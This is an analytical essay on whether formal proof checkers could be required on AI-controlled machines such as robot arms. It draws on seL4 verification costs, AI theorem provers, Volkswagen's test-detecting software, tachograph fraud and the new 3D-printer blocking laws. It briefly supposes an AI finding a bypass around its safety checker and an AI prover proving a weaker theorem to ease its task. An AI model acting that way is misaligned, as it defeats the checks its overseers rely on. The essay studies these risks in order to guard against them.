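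Verified software was expensive for most of its history. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, estimates that the project took about 25 person-years, including design, code and a lot of new research. The proof took about 20 of those, of which roughly nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The group thought it could repeat the work in less than ten. A blog post by a member of the team, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), puts the cost below $400 per line of code, excluding one-off investments, and estimates that this was only two to three times as much as a comparable unverified kernel had cost. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code.

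A proof checker is much smaller than a kernel. At $400 per line, a 300-line checker would cost about $120,000, a small expense for a company that sells thousands of robots. The checker also needs an operating system and drivers, but a manufacturer could use seL4, whose proofs are free.

Official evaluation may cost more than the proof. The Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, and the EU already requires a security certificate of this kind for tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours. Trustworthy Systems quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code at the second-highest level, or about $8.7 million for software the size of seL4. The same team's 2009 account of the project gives $10,000 per line, or $87 million. Because these figures differ by a factor of ten, they are a poor basis for a budget. They also don't include how long evaluation takes, which can matter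 as much as the price to a manufacturer launching a product. In the EU, the shortage of notified bodies would add to the wait.

Even the highest level, level seven, does not require proof of the code. According to the seL4 project, it requires formal models of the security policy, the functions and the design, with formal links between them, but the link from the design to the code can be informal. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, is looser still. It recommends formal verification for its two highest risk classes, but engineers can satisfy the recommendation with ordinary testing against a formal specification. Manufacturers might therefore be able to satisfy a law that required "formal verification", without defining it, without producing any proofs.

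Aviation offers a better model. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. A supplement, DO-333, requires developers who use formal methods to write in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, show that their method of analysis is sound, and justify every assumption. Another supplement, DO-330, covers the tools, because a faulty tool could let a faulty program pass. The seL4 project expects its proof tool, Isabelle, to meet these requirements, but knows of nobody who has taken it through the process. Railways have also long used proof, including to develop safety software for Paris's driverless Métro Line 14, which opened in 1998.

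#### What AI has changed

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software solely to the need to write proofs by hand. AI is quickly removing this obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 statements in its test. Experts working with the system needed 71.1% less effort to write proofs. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (Xu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI prover called Aleph has since reached 94% on a benchmark drawn from real verification projects.

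Xu and colleagues also collected prices. Aleph costs an average of $68 per problem on a set of university competition problems, and a simpler system, AxProverBase, averages $12.60 across several benchmarks. Verifying seL4 involves about 70,000 statements, or 140,000 counting every version in the project's history. At $12.60 each, proving them would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. Nobody has measured this cost directly, and the estimate is optimistic in one respect, because AxProverBase solved only 54% of the competition problems. But prices are falling. The team cut costs to between a half and a fifth of those of Amazon's comparable system by letting the AI edit the structure of a proof instead of its text.

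A robot's software may be harder to verify than these averages suggest. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* points out that the usual benchmarks for Coq, a widely used proof tool, consist almost entirely of programs that do one thing at a time. They leave out concurrency and memory shared between processes. A robot reads its sensors while it drives its motors, so its software needs both.

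*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) raises a different worry, that people may not understand AI-written proofs because the reasons for each step are missing. This hardly matters for judging whether the code is correct, since a small program checks the steps. It matters more when a change breaks the proof and somebody has to work out why. An examiner should also check that the AI has not made its task easier by proving a weaker theorem.

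AI has therefore reduced the cost of the part that a small checker could already afford, but testing the scanner on 30,000 people costs as much as before.

### Approving each model, each update or each action

As long as the AI can act only through the checker, the machine should not need to be approved again for a new model, which is the approach's largest saving. But a more capable model may find a bypass that the examiner's attack team missed. An authority should therefore repeat the attack tests as AI improves, even if the manufacturer hasn't changed the machine, because the owner may connect it to a newer model.

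Updates to the checker, the specification or the sensors do need approval, and here the seL4 project provides real experience. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, described it as the only proof of its size that anyone had kept current while the software changed, in their case over almost a decade. The cost of re-proving depended on how far a change spread through the code:

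| Change to seL4 | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | Low, and roughly proportional to the size of the change |
| A simple new function, written in one day | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, address spaces and other large features | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A redesign affecting less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The redesign took a lot of work because it broke assumptions that proofs elsewhere relied on. One seL4 developer has called predicting the work such changes require "a bit of a black art". This uncertainty is awkward for an approval office, which has to tell manufacturers how long they will wait. A checker with a few hundred lines would have fewer hidden dependencies, and a manufacturer would have less reason to change it.

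A well-organised approval file would also reduce the examiner's work. Ciliberto and colleagues arrange their assumptions as a tree, so that if one changes, a reviewer can trace which arguments depend on it. The tree resembles the safety case that vehicle regulators now ask for. If a robot maker switched to a different scanner, the examiner would repeat the distance tests but would not need to recheck the proof of the checker's code.

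No official could approve every action, so the machine has to do it. The AI has to find each proof in time and at a reasonable price. A robot arm that requests ten movements a second makes 864,000 requests a day. At AxProverBase's average of $12.60 per problem, the proofs would cost about $11 million a day. Routine actions therefore need rules whose proofs are simple arithmetic. Ciliberto and colleagues expect reusable templates and ready-made lemmas to make the proofs for many requests this simple, but they have not measured how many.

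They also want any evaluation to count completed tasks and refused requests as well as violations, because a checker that refuses everything would allow no violations. An examiner should do the same, because if a robot stops every few minutes for no good reason, its owner will look for a way to switch the checker off.

### Can anyone specify physical safety?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as an answer to AI risk, argues that Tegmark and Omohundro promise far more than proof can deliver. Proofs are about symbols, so somebody first has to represent the relevant part of the world in symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in a computer that guided the landing. The proof did not rule out a short circuit in that computer or a failed landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes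 only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission to software.

Biology is much harder to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The starting conditions are also hard to measure. Mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though it broadly supports using AI to write verified software.

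Dickson adds that a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer would not show that the synthesizer on the bench is the one the proof describes, so someone would have to keep inspecting the machine.

Omohundro accepts most of these specific points but draws a different conclusion. He wants engineers to design systems that can be verified, rather than try to verify whatever they build. He argues that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has models and design rules, which researchers have begun to translate into formal languages. When asked whether he hoped to prove that a brain-like AI would always act safely, he answered that his concern was infrastructure. He wants proofs that a specified class of attackers cannot violate a specified criterion, for example by extracting a cryptographic key.

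The appeal to physics adds little, because engineers don't calculate a robot's braking distance from quantum theory. They choose approximations for each application and leave a margin for whatever they can't model. But an examiner of a robot arm needs only a cautious figure for the braking rate, which tests can provide. Omohundro's point about design is much stronger, because a designer can often replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, the arm can be designed to treat every unexpected object as a person.

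The two are also closer than they seem. Dickson expects cars and drones to become safer by checking proofs about approximate models of their surroundings while they operate, although he rejects any guarantee that they will never hurt anyone. A checker on a robot arm would do roughly what he describes. They disagree mainly about viruses, persuasion and other harms that work through human bodies and minds. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much more than with models of the world. The results on seL4 support his optimism about proofs but give no reason to think anyone can now model the effects of a new virus.

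His critique applies least to properties of the machine's own digital state. Engineers can prove that the software sends no command to the motor drive without a check, or that the machine installs only signed updates, provided the processor works. The critique also applies less to limits on quantities inside the machine, such as a joint's speed or the volume a pump delivers, because the designer chooses the sensor, can add a second one to confirm its readings, and doesn't have to account for differences in bystanders' clothing.

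For distance to a person, the most that can be proved is that the arm will stop in time if the sensor's reading is within a stated error. An authority could reasonably approve that guarantee, as long as the certificate gives the sensor's measured failure rate alongside the theorem.

An examiner could not verify the claim "this DNA is harmless." A regulator could replace it with a narrower rule, such as that an order must not match any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. A computer can check that exactly, but biologists have to write the list, and no proof can identify any dangerous sequences they left out.

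A robot with an internet connection raises a similar problem. A series of ordinary-looking messages might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, and to rule this out an examiner would need a model of every system the robot could reach. Here the designer can easily avoid the problem by letting the robot contact only a few fixed addresses, and an engineer can prove that the robot is restricted to them.

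## Have approved vehicles and devices resisted cheating?

Type approval has a poor record against cheating by manufacturers and a mixed record against cheating by users. A manufacturer controls the software before an examiner sees the product, and Volkswagen used that control to sell millions of diesel cars that ran their emission controls fully only when a test might be under way. A user has to tamper with a finished machine, and the closest precedent for that is the tachograph, because many drivers and hauliers have a financial reason to falsify its record of working hours.

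### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

Laboratories test a car's emissions on rollers while a driver follows a published speed profile. The American city profile, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Because the conditions are public, a manufacturer can write software that recognises the test.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the software of the engine computer and from technical documents that circulate among car tuners. The software kept a variable called the "acoustic condition", which was set to 1 whenever a test might be under way. In its mature form it worked as follows:

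1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If all of them were within set limits, it assumed a test and ran the emission controls fully.
2. It then compared the distance covered with the time elapsed. It stored up to ten pairs of curves, and each pair gave the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular test could have covered by that moment.
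3. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software ruled out a test and switched to its road settings, which released more nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful pollutant.

Volkswagen would have been exposed if its software had mistaken a test for an ordinary drive, whereas mistaking an ordinary drive for a test only kept the car's emissions low for longer. In December 2014, new software for the Passat added a steering check. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees for longer than a second, the software ruled out several of the tests, because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to turn corners. By then, California's regulator had already begun to investigate Volkswagen.

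Volkswagen had an engineering reason to cheat. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, but it had to last 120,000.

Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, appears to have written the code, and Volkswagen configured it by choosing the constants stored with it. The same program could therefore be harmless or illegal depending on those constants, and an examiner who approved the code without them would have missed the difference. Contag and colleagues found the defeat device in 406 versions of the software, and in 73 of those every test profile was switched off.

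### The road measurements of 2014

A small university project exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to do the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official laboratory test, where the NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

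| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route | Not part of the laboratory test |

The engines were warm and showed no fault codes, which ruled out cold engines and malfunctions as explanations for the high emissions. Thompson and colleagues did not name the makes and warned against generalising from three cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two worst were Volkswagens.

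American regulators then demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that about 590,000 cars in the United States were affected, with emissions of up to 40 times the standard. Volkswagen admitted to 11 million cars worldwide.

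### Why approval missed it

The United States and the EU both already banned defeat devices, which are features that make the emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) notes that the two jurisdictions' definitions were almost identical.

The main weakness was the test. It followed a single, precisely defined procedure, and *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out that programming a car to recognise it was trivial. General Motors exploited this kind of weakness before Volkswagen did. In the early 1990s, laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so General Motors had Cadillac engines switch to a dirtier fuel mixture when the driver turned it on.

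The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019) summarises further problems with European approval from a parliamentary inquiry. Approval authorities never looked for defeat devices. They and their testing companies did only the minimum checks the law required, and earned a significant part of their income from manufacturers' fees. Manufacturers chose the testing company, hosted most tests in their own laboratories, and could run the tests as often as they liked before the official one. After approval, hardly anyone checked the cars again.

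The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, had warned in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. But cheating was hard to notice because most diesels, including those that didn't cheat, performed much worse outside the test. When several governments retested diesels after the scandal, almost all recent models exceeded the limits on the road, some by more than ten times.

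### Would disclosure or proof have caught it?

American law already required manufacturers to disclose such software, and the EPA alleged that Volkswagen's switches were "neither described nor justified" in its applications for certification. A company that intends to cheat can leave the cheat out of its description, so a duty to describe the software mainly makes punishment easier afterwards.

Access to the software itself would have helped more, but only if somebody knew what to look for. The diagram of the "acoustic condition" is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page Bosch document, under a name that suggests engine noise. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches the code for pairs of distance curves. It analysed 924 versions of the software in under two minutes each on average, far faster than any test on rollers. The team had already studied the trick by hand, so they knew what to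 look for. They also found a cheat in the Fiat 500X that their program cannot detect. It uses a timer to exploit the short length of official tests.

Whether a proof would have caught Volkswagen depends on the specification. If the law had required a proof that NOx stays below the limit during the official test, Volkswagen could have supplied a valid one, because its software did keep NOx below the limit during the test. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) makes this point with a toy emission controller that cheats outside the laboratory but still satisfies a formal definition of clean software, because the definition covers only the laboratory's inputs.

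A better specification also covers drives that resemble the test. Let i be the official speed profile and i′ another drive, with emissions o and o′. The rule is then

if d(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ, then d(o, o′) ≤ κₒ

where d measures how far apart two drives or two emission results are, and the two κ values are tolerances chosen in advance. In words, a small change in the driving may cause only a small change in the exhaust.

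*Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes an experiment that tested a car against this rule without access to its software. The researchers drove the old European test cycle, then two altered versions whose speed always stayed less than 15 km/h from the original. One version changed NOx emissions by only about 24 milligrams per kilometre. The other, which added a wave to the speed profile, raised them from roughly 180 to 584 milligrams per kilometre, a clear violation.

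Volkswagen could not have proved that its cars obeyed such a rule, at least if the tolerances were wide enough to include a drive outside the stored curves. However, the rule does not cover driving that is very different from the test, such as a steep climb with a trailer. Because the rule concerns the exhaust, laboratory measurements would also have to establish how much NOx the software's commands produce.

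A regulator could write a narrower rule for the software alone, allowing its commands to depend on a list of engine measurements but never on the steering angle or a stored distance curve. Engineers can prove whether software follows such a rule, and this one would have exposed Volkswagen's device as built. American law allows weaker emission controls while an engine starts, or where they are needed to prevent damage or an accident. The list would need care because engine temperature is a legitimate reason to adjust the controls but can also indicate that a test is under way. A determined manufacturer would look for a way to detect tests using only permitted measurements.

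Precise specifications have already helped to find one cheat. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019) describes a group that translated the EU's new road test into a formal language and used it to analyse an Audi A7. The results suggested that the car contained a defeat device, which Audi later confirmed. For examiners who have the code, a survey by D'Argenio and Köhl covers model checking, which explores the states a program can reach instead of sampling a few of them.

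Code that detects when a device is being tested would be hard to hide in a proof checker because the checker is so small. A dishonest manufacturer would probably put it in the software that routes commands, so that commands pass through the checker during the examination and bypass it afterwards. The proof that nothing bypasses the checker should therefore cover the constants in the version on sale, and the examiner should also test units bought from ordinary shops.

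### What the EU changed

Since May 2016, manufacturers have had to declare every strategy by which the software changes the emission controls, and the conditions that trigger it. If investigators find an undeclared strategy, the omission itself is a breach. This is an improvement because an authority no longer has to start by showing what the strategy was for.

The EU also added a test in real traffic, with portable instruments like those used in California. At first it allowed diesel cars 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, which was more than twice the laboratory limit of 80 but well below the roughly 450 and 800 milligrams that earlier generations had averaged on the road. Manufacturers could not meet the new limit by changing software alone and had to fit better exhaust treatment. By November 2018 a German motoring club listed 463 types of diesel car that had passed.

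A road test also has limits, because it excludes temperatures below −7°C and aggressive driving. The European Court of Auditors saw a risk that manufacturers would design for these new boundaries as they had for the old ones. In-service checks are meant to reduce this risk. Approval authorities must now test some cars already on the road, and market surveillance authorities must test one vehicle for every 40,000 registered. A fifth of those tests must be for emissions, which means about three cars a year in the Netherlands. The Joint Research Centre planned to test another 40 to 50 models itself.

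Enforcement in the EU had been even weaker than testing. By February 2019 no EU country had penalised any manufacturer for breaking the type-approval rules, although some had used consumer or commercial law. In the United States, Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, on top of the cost of repairing cars or taking them off the road. The Commission's power to suspend approvals and impose fines where national authorities have not was a response to the weak enforcement in the EU.

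Repairs after the sale were also disappointing. Volkswagen recalled more than eight million cars in the EU, mostly for new software. Motoring clubs tested nine repaired vehicles on a motorway cycle and found that NOx had fallen by an average of 25%, to 590 milligrams per kilometre. The sample is small, but this suggests that cars designed to rely on a cheat are hard to fix cheaply.

All these reforms concern manufacturers. An owner who removes a diesel car's soot filter to save on maintenance can increase its soot emissions 20 to 50 times. The EU's approval, in-service and surveillance rules don't cover this tampering, so each country deals with it under national law.

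### The tachograph

EU law limits how long lorry and bus drivers may work without a rest, and the tachograph is the main way to enforce those limits. New heavy vehicles have carried a digital version since 2006 and a "smart" version, with satellite positioning, since 2019. EU Reporter's *Stronger and more unified enforcement of EU rules in international road transport* reports that heavy vehicles working outside their home country have needed the second version of the smart tachograph since August 2025. Vans of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes in international haulage followed in July 2026, according to *Mandatory tachograph security updates are coming. But who should pay?* on the trade news site Trans.info.

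The system has three main parts:

- **Motion sensor.** This sits at the gearbox, detects movement and sends an encrypted signal along a cable.
- **Vehicle unit.** This is the computer in the cab, which stores the times of driving and rest.
- **Cards.** Each driver has a personal smart card that carries a copy of the record. Workshops have their own cards, which let them inspect and calibrate the equipment.

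An approved workshop seals the connection between sensor and gearbox, so an inspector can see whether anyone has disturbed it. The smart versions can also send data by radio to a roadside inspector.

Galileo GNSS's *Important milestones towards the new European Smart Tachograph* describes the three certificates a manufacturer needs before it can sell any of these components. The functional certificate confirms that the component does its job, and the interoperability certificate confirms that it works with the rest of the system, such as other companies' cards. For the security certificate, evaluators test the component against a protection profile, a published list of threats and the defences the component must have. The EU's 2016 technical regulation requires Common Criteria level four out of seven, plus the scheme's most demanding search for vulnerabilities. Level four doesn't require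 formal proof, so the tachograph's record is evidence about expert evaluation rather than about formal proof.

The tachograph also differs from a proof checker in that it records conduct but does not block it. A driver who exceeds the limit only has to falsify the record, and the police may discover it weeks later. A checker would stop the forbidden action itself, but each refusal would immediately frustrate the owner, which is a stronger reason to remove the device. The acceptable rate of cheating also differs, because a tired driver adds a small risk to a large existing one, whereas a single unchecked DNA synthesizer could contribute to a catastrophe.

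### How often users cheat

Nobody knows how many tachographs people have manipulated. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) collected early figures for the EU and the United Kingdom. *HGVs* (2016), a note by the road safety organisation ETSC, summarises a ministry report on Germany. *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise* (2021), by the European traffic police network ROADPOL, gives results from two of the network's joint campaigns.

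| Checks | Share with an offence | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU countries, 2007–2008 | About 3% of 9 million checks | Every offence involving the equipment, including driving without a card |
| United Kingdom, reported in 2011 | 10–20% | Fraud or manipulation |
| Germany, 2015 | 25% of 22,000 lorries | Signs of manipulation |
| European campaign, October 2020 | 0.16% of 206,304 lorries | Manipulation that police detected |
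| European campaign, February 2021 | 0.24% of 329,429 lorries and buses | Manipulation that police detected |

The highest rate is about 160 times the lowest, and differences in honesty can't explain much of that gap. In Germany, inspectors had picked out the 22,000 lorries specifically to examine their tachograph records. The European campaigns looked for everything from seat belts to drunkenness, so police probably spent little time on each tachograph. The rates also depend on what counts as cheating. In February 2021 police found another 4,255 tachographs that drivers had not managed properly, and counting those would raise the rate from 0.24% to about 1.5%. Particle.news' *Spain's Truck-and-Bus Checks Cite 5,706 Drivers After 26,189 Inspections* reports 257 penalties for misuse or manipulation in a more recent week of checks, or about 1% of inspections.

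Cheating rates found in roadside checks can be too high or too low. Police often choose lorries from companies with a bad record, which raises the rate. Remote checks raise it further. According to Trans.info, the German authorities carried out 750,000 of them in 2023 and now stop a lorry only on concrete suspicion. Inspectors also miss well-hidden devices because the sensor is hard to reach at the roadside, which lowers the rate. The Commission said its figures could not simply be extrapolated to all vehicles, and used 2% as a cautious working assumption for breaches of the tachograph rules. That would be 120,000 of the six million vehicles that had tachographs in 2010.

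With an approved device, regular workshop inspections and millions of roadside checks, perhaps one user in fifty still broke the rules. An authority planning for checkers could use that figure as a rough guide, but laboratories and factories have no equivalent of the roadside check.

### Where the cheating happens

Police organisations told the Commission that about 40% of tachograph fraud involved driver cards and about 30% involved interference with the motion sensor's signal. A driver might use a colleague's card, or report a card lost to get a second one. A borrowed card is genuine, so it passes the vehicle unit's cryptographic checks. Better verification of the vehicle unit's software would not have prevented this type of fraud.

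Seals were another weak point because the EU set no minimum standard for them. Some broke easily, and forgers sold copies online. Workshops were a more serious weakness. When countries chose workshops for the digital tachograph, they tried to exclude those involved in earlier fraud, estimated at around 30% of the old network. Some haulage companies owned the workshop that calibrated their own tachographs. The Netherlands responded with surprise checks, in which an inspector asks for a second calibration immediately after the first and compares the results. A robot's checker would also depend on whoever adjusts its sensors.

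The incentive to cheat is strong, as staff costs make up 30 to 40% of a haulier's operating costs. In the Commission's 2011 comparison, the fine for the most serious offences ranged from €58 in Malta to €5,000 or more in Germany and three other countries. Enforcement in Germany can now go well beyond a roadside fine. The European Labour Authority's *Inspection innovations used during road transport inspections* describes a case in which inspectors found a complex manipulation device and banned the vehicle from the road until it was legal again and a €30,000 deposit had been paid.

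The 2011 assessment also found that several of the security mechanisms the rules prescribed had become too weak for the required level of certification, and that the legislation had no procedure for replacing them. The second version of the smart tachograph is easier to update, and manufacturers soon had to update it.

### The security updates of 2026

Both makes of the second-version smart tachograph on the market were found to have security vulnerabilities after they had passed all their tests and gone on sale. When this happens, national approval authorities must inform the Commission of the measures needed. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* lists the affected models. Updates became compulsory on 15 July 2026 for Continental's DTCO 1381 4.1, and on 1 September for four revisions of Stoneridge's SE5000-8.1. Each corrected version has its own approval number.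 The list doesn't describe the flaws, and no public data show whether anyone exploited them.

The system worked in that the authorities learned of the flaws, approved new software and made it mandatory, but it was slow. A vehicle already on the road needs the update only at its next periodic inspection, and inspections can be two years apart. A lorry that passed in early July 2026 can legally run the vulnerable software until July 2028. For a checker on a dangerous machine, an authority would need the power to require a repair within days and a way to deliver it without a workshop visit.

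The updates also started a dispute over who should pay for them. Stoneridge covers the cost of its own, while Continental's tachograph business, now called Aumovio, makes operators buy a voucher. IRU (2026), the international association of road hauliers, objects that its members bought approved equipment in good faith and should not pay for flaws discovered later. It points out that Stoneridge's decision shows Aumovio does not have to charge. The Polish hauliers' association TLP has demanded free updates, refunds for vouchers already sold, and payment for the extra work in the workshops, and has prepared legal action in case Aumovio refuses.

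Hauliers have little bargaining power because they must have a tachograph and only two companies supply them. Ireland's Road Safety Authority confirms that no other company has approval for the second version. Authorities also have little bargaining power. If they withdrew one company's approval over a security flaw, a large share of Europe's lorries would have no legal tachograph, and the other company would struggle to supply replacements quickly. Requiring certification may have helped keep the market this small, although the sources on the dispute don't settle that. A law requiring certified checkers could produce the same kind of market, so legislators should decide before the first sale who pays for repairs.

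## Can a machine be required to check each job before it runs?

Lawmakers have started to require machines to check each job before it runs. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could make 3D printers check every file for gun parts before printing it. A US federal policy from November requires new DNA synthesizers bought with or by recipients of federal research money to refuse unscreened jobs. These rules go further than the tachograph, which only records what a driver does. They resemble a proof-checking requirement in that a built-in check comes between the command and the action, but the check compares the job with a list of forbidden items and doesn't require a proof.

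### The printer laws

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design. Software called a slicer turns the design into instructions, and the printer's firmware carries them out. Some people use printers to make guns without serial numbers, or small devices that turn a semi-automatic pistol into a machine gun.

New York's governor signed the state's 3D printer law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *New York 3D printer blocking technology mandate*. The law's text, in the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), defines blocking technology as measures "capable of ensuring" that a printer starts no job until a detection algorithm has checked the file and determined that it would not produce a firearm or illegal firearm parts. A companion section, the New York State Senate's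 *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans the sale of printers without blocking technology.

California's AB 2047 passed its last vote by 60 to 18 (LegiScan, *CA AB2047*, 2026) and became law on 26 September. Its final text (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026) defines blocking technology almost identically, but the two laws differ in most other respects.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 3D printers, and machines that cut material away under the control of a design file | 3D printers |
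| Who sets the standard | A state agency, advised by a working group of experts | The state Department of Justice, once the standards body ASTM International has published an industry standard |
| Approval before sale | None specified | The department may require self-declaration |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, after the attorney general has verified them | Printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry |
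| Penalties | $5,000 per product for gun industry members; also injunctions, restitution and private lawsuits | None specified |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the agency issues its rules | One year after the department issues its rules |
| If the technology proves infeasible | No rules until the working group finds it feasible | No rules unless the industry standard shows that it is feasible |

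New York's working group must meet within 90 days of the section taking effect and report within a year. The agency then has nine months to write the rules. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the ban will start three years after the section takes effect. California's department must start looking for an ASTM standard by July 2027 and has 24 months to issue rules after finding a suitable one. Even if it finds one at its first check that July, the ban might not start until mid-2030. If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to look.

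California's legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The June draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), contained several provisions that are not in the final law. It would have required the department to publish performance standards itself by September 2028, manufacturers to declare each model compliant, and the department to publish a list of those models. Sellers would have faced penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and disabling the technology in order to make guns would have been a crime.

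The August amendments made ASTM's standard a precondition. *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), an article on the 3D printing news site Fabbaloo, reports that ASTM had nothing on the subject at the time. It speculates that legislators doubted the technology would work but didn't want to vote against a gun-control bill, so they left ASTM to take the blame.

Whatever the motive, the clause lets a private body stop the law by doing nothing. A legislature might well want a similar feasibility clause in a proof-checking law, since nobody has shown that checkers work on most kinds of machine. New York's version is the better model because its working group can stop the law only by reporting that the technology is infeasible, and can reverse that finding later.

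### Error rates, firmware and privacy

Everytown, the gun-safety group that sponsored California's bill, counts the state's police chiefs and medical association among its supporters. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the group says that suitable technology already exists and that printer manufacturers only need to install it. It describes several teenagers who were making guns at home, including one in San Jose with 27 finished or nearly finished weapons. The bill's author cites Everytown's finding that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. The analysis doesn't give the starting number, so the increase doesn't show how common the guns are.

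The best argument for the laws is that existing rules punish people after they have made a gun, while a check in the printer could stop them beforehand. Even a simple check that experts can get around could be useful, because a teenager who downloads a popular design may not know how to evade it.

Opponents include groups that seldom work together. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, says that 3D printing professionals believe the technology does not exist and cannot be built. EFF also argues that the algorithms cannot do what the New York law requires. Fabbaloo gives the most concrete reason, that a gun barrel and an ordinary tube can have the same shape. The only difference between a replica and a weapon, or a tube and a barrel, may be what the owner intends to do with it.

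This dispute is partly about error rates, but neither side gives any. A detector can block a harmless file (a false positive) or let a gun part through (a false negative). Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, and that a detector catches 99% of gun parts and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of other files. These numbers are invented and probably generous to the detector. In ten million jobs, it would catch 99 of the 100 gun parts and block about 10,000 harmless jobs, so roughly one blocked job in a hundred would be a gun part.

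California's June draft told the department to set acceptable rates for both kinds of error, and barred it from requiring the technology to block every gun part. The final law doesn't mention error rates, and it still defines the technology as "capable of ensuring" that the printer runs no job without a favourable result. The department will presumably have to set the rates anyway.

A checking requirement could also restrict open-source firmware. According to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, EFF argued that the proposed crime of disabling the technology would effectively criminalise firmware written by outsiders. The legislature dropped the crime, which answers that objection for California, but manufacturers could still lock their printers. The June draft would have accepted a printer that takes instructions from only one slicer, possibly the manufacturer's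 own. A future standard could allow the same design, which would suit any manufacturer that wants to keep customers using its software. Wi-Fi router makers had a similar incentive when the FCC told them to protect their radio settings.

Large printer makers had said little by August. Fabbaloo suggests that companies such as Stratasys and 3D Systems felt safe because earlier drafts exempted many industrial printers. The final law has no such exemption, although the department may create one.

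EFF describes the New York requirement as surveillance software because it would scan every design a user creates. California's law would let a printer do the check itself, because blocking technology can be hardware or firmware. Fabbaloo says the printers would have to be online and send their files to an outside service, which would expose trade secrets and private projects, but the law doesn't require this. A printer that did its own checks would need regular updates as new gun designs appeared, and a cheap one might not have enough computing power. A remote service avoids both problems, but its operator could see everyone's designs.

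New York's definition appears to include computer-controlled lathes, although a critic quoted in Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* objects that nobody makes lathes "phone home before turning metal". The definition covers any machine that cuts an object to a digital design, so it could affect factories as well as hobbyists.

A requirement to install a checker would also face uncertainty under American constitutional law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a duty to install particular software might count as compelled speech. It found the case law unsettled, but cited a 2026 appeals court decision that treats computer code as inherently functional and protects it only if it expresses ideas. A checker that permits or blocks a motor command expresses very little, so on that reasoning the requirement should be fairly safe from a compelled-speech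 challenge.

### Benchtop DNA synthesizers

A benchtop DNA synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory from a sequence entered as text. Carter's report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, explains that nearly all synthetic DNA came from central suppliers at the time. A supplier can examine every order before filling it, but no supplier sees what a laboratory makes on its own synthesizer.

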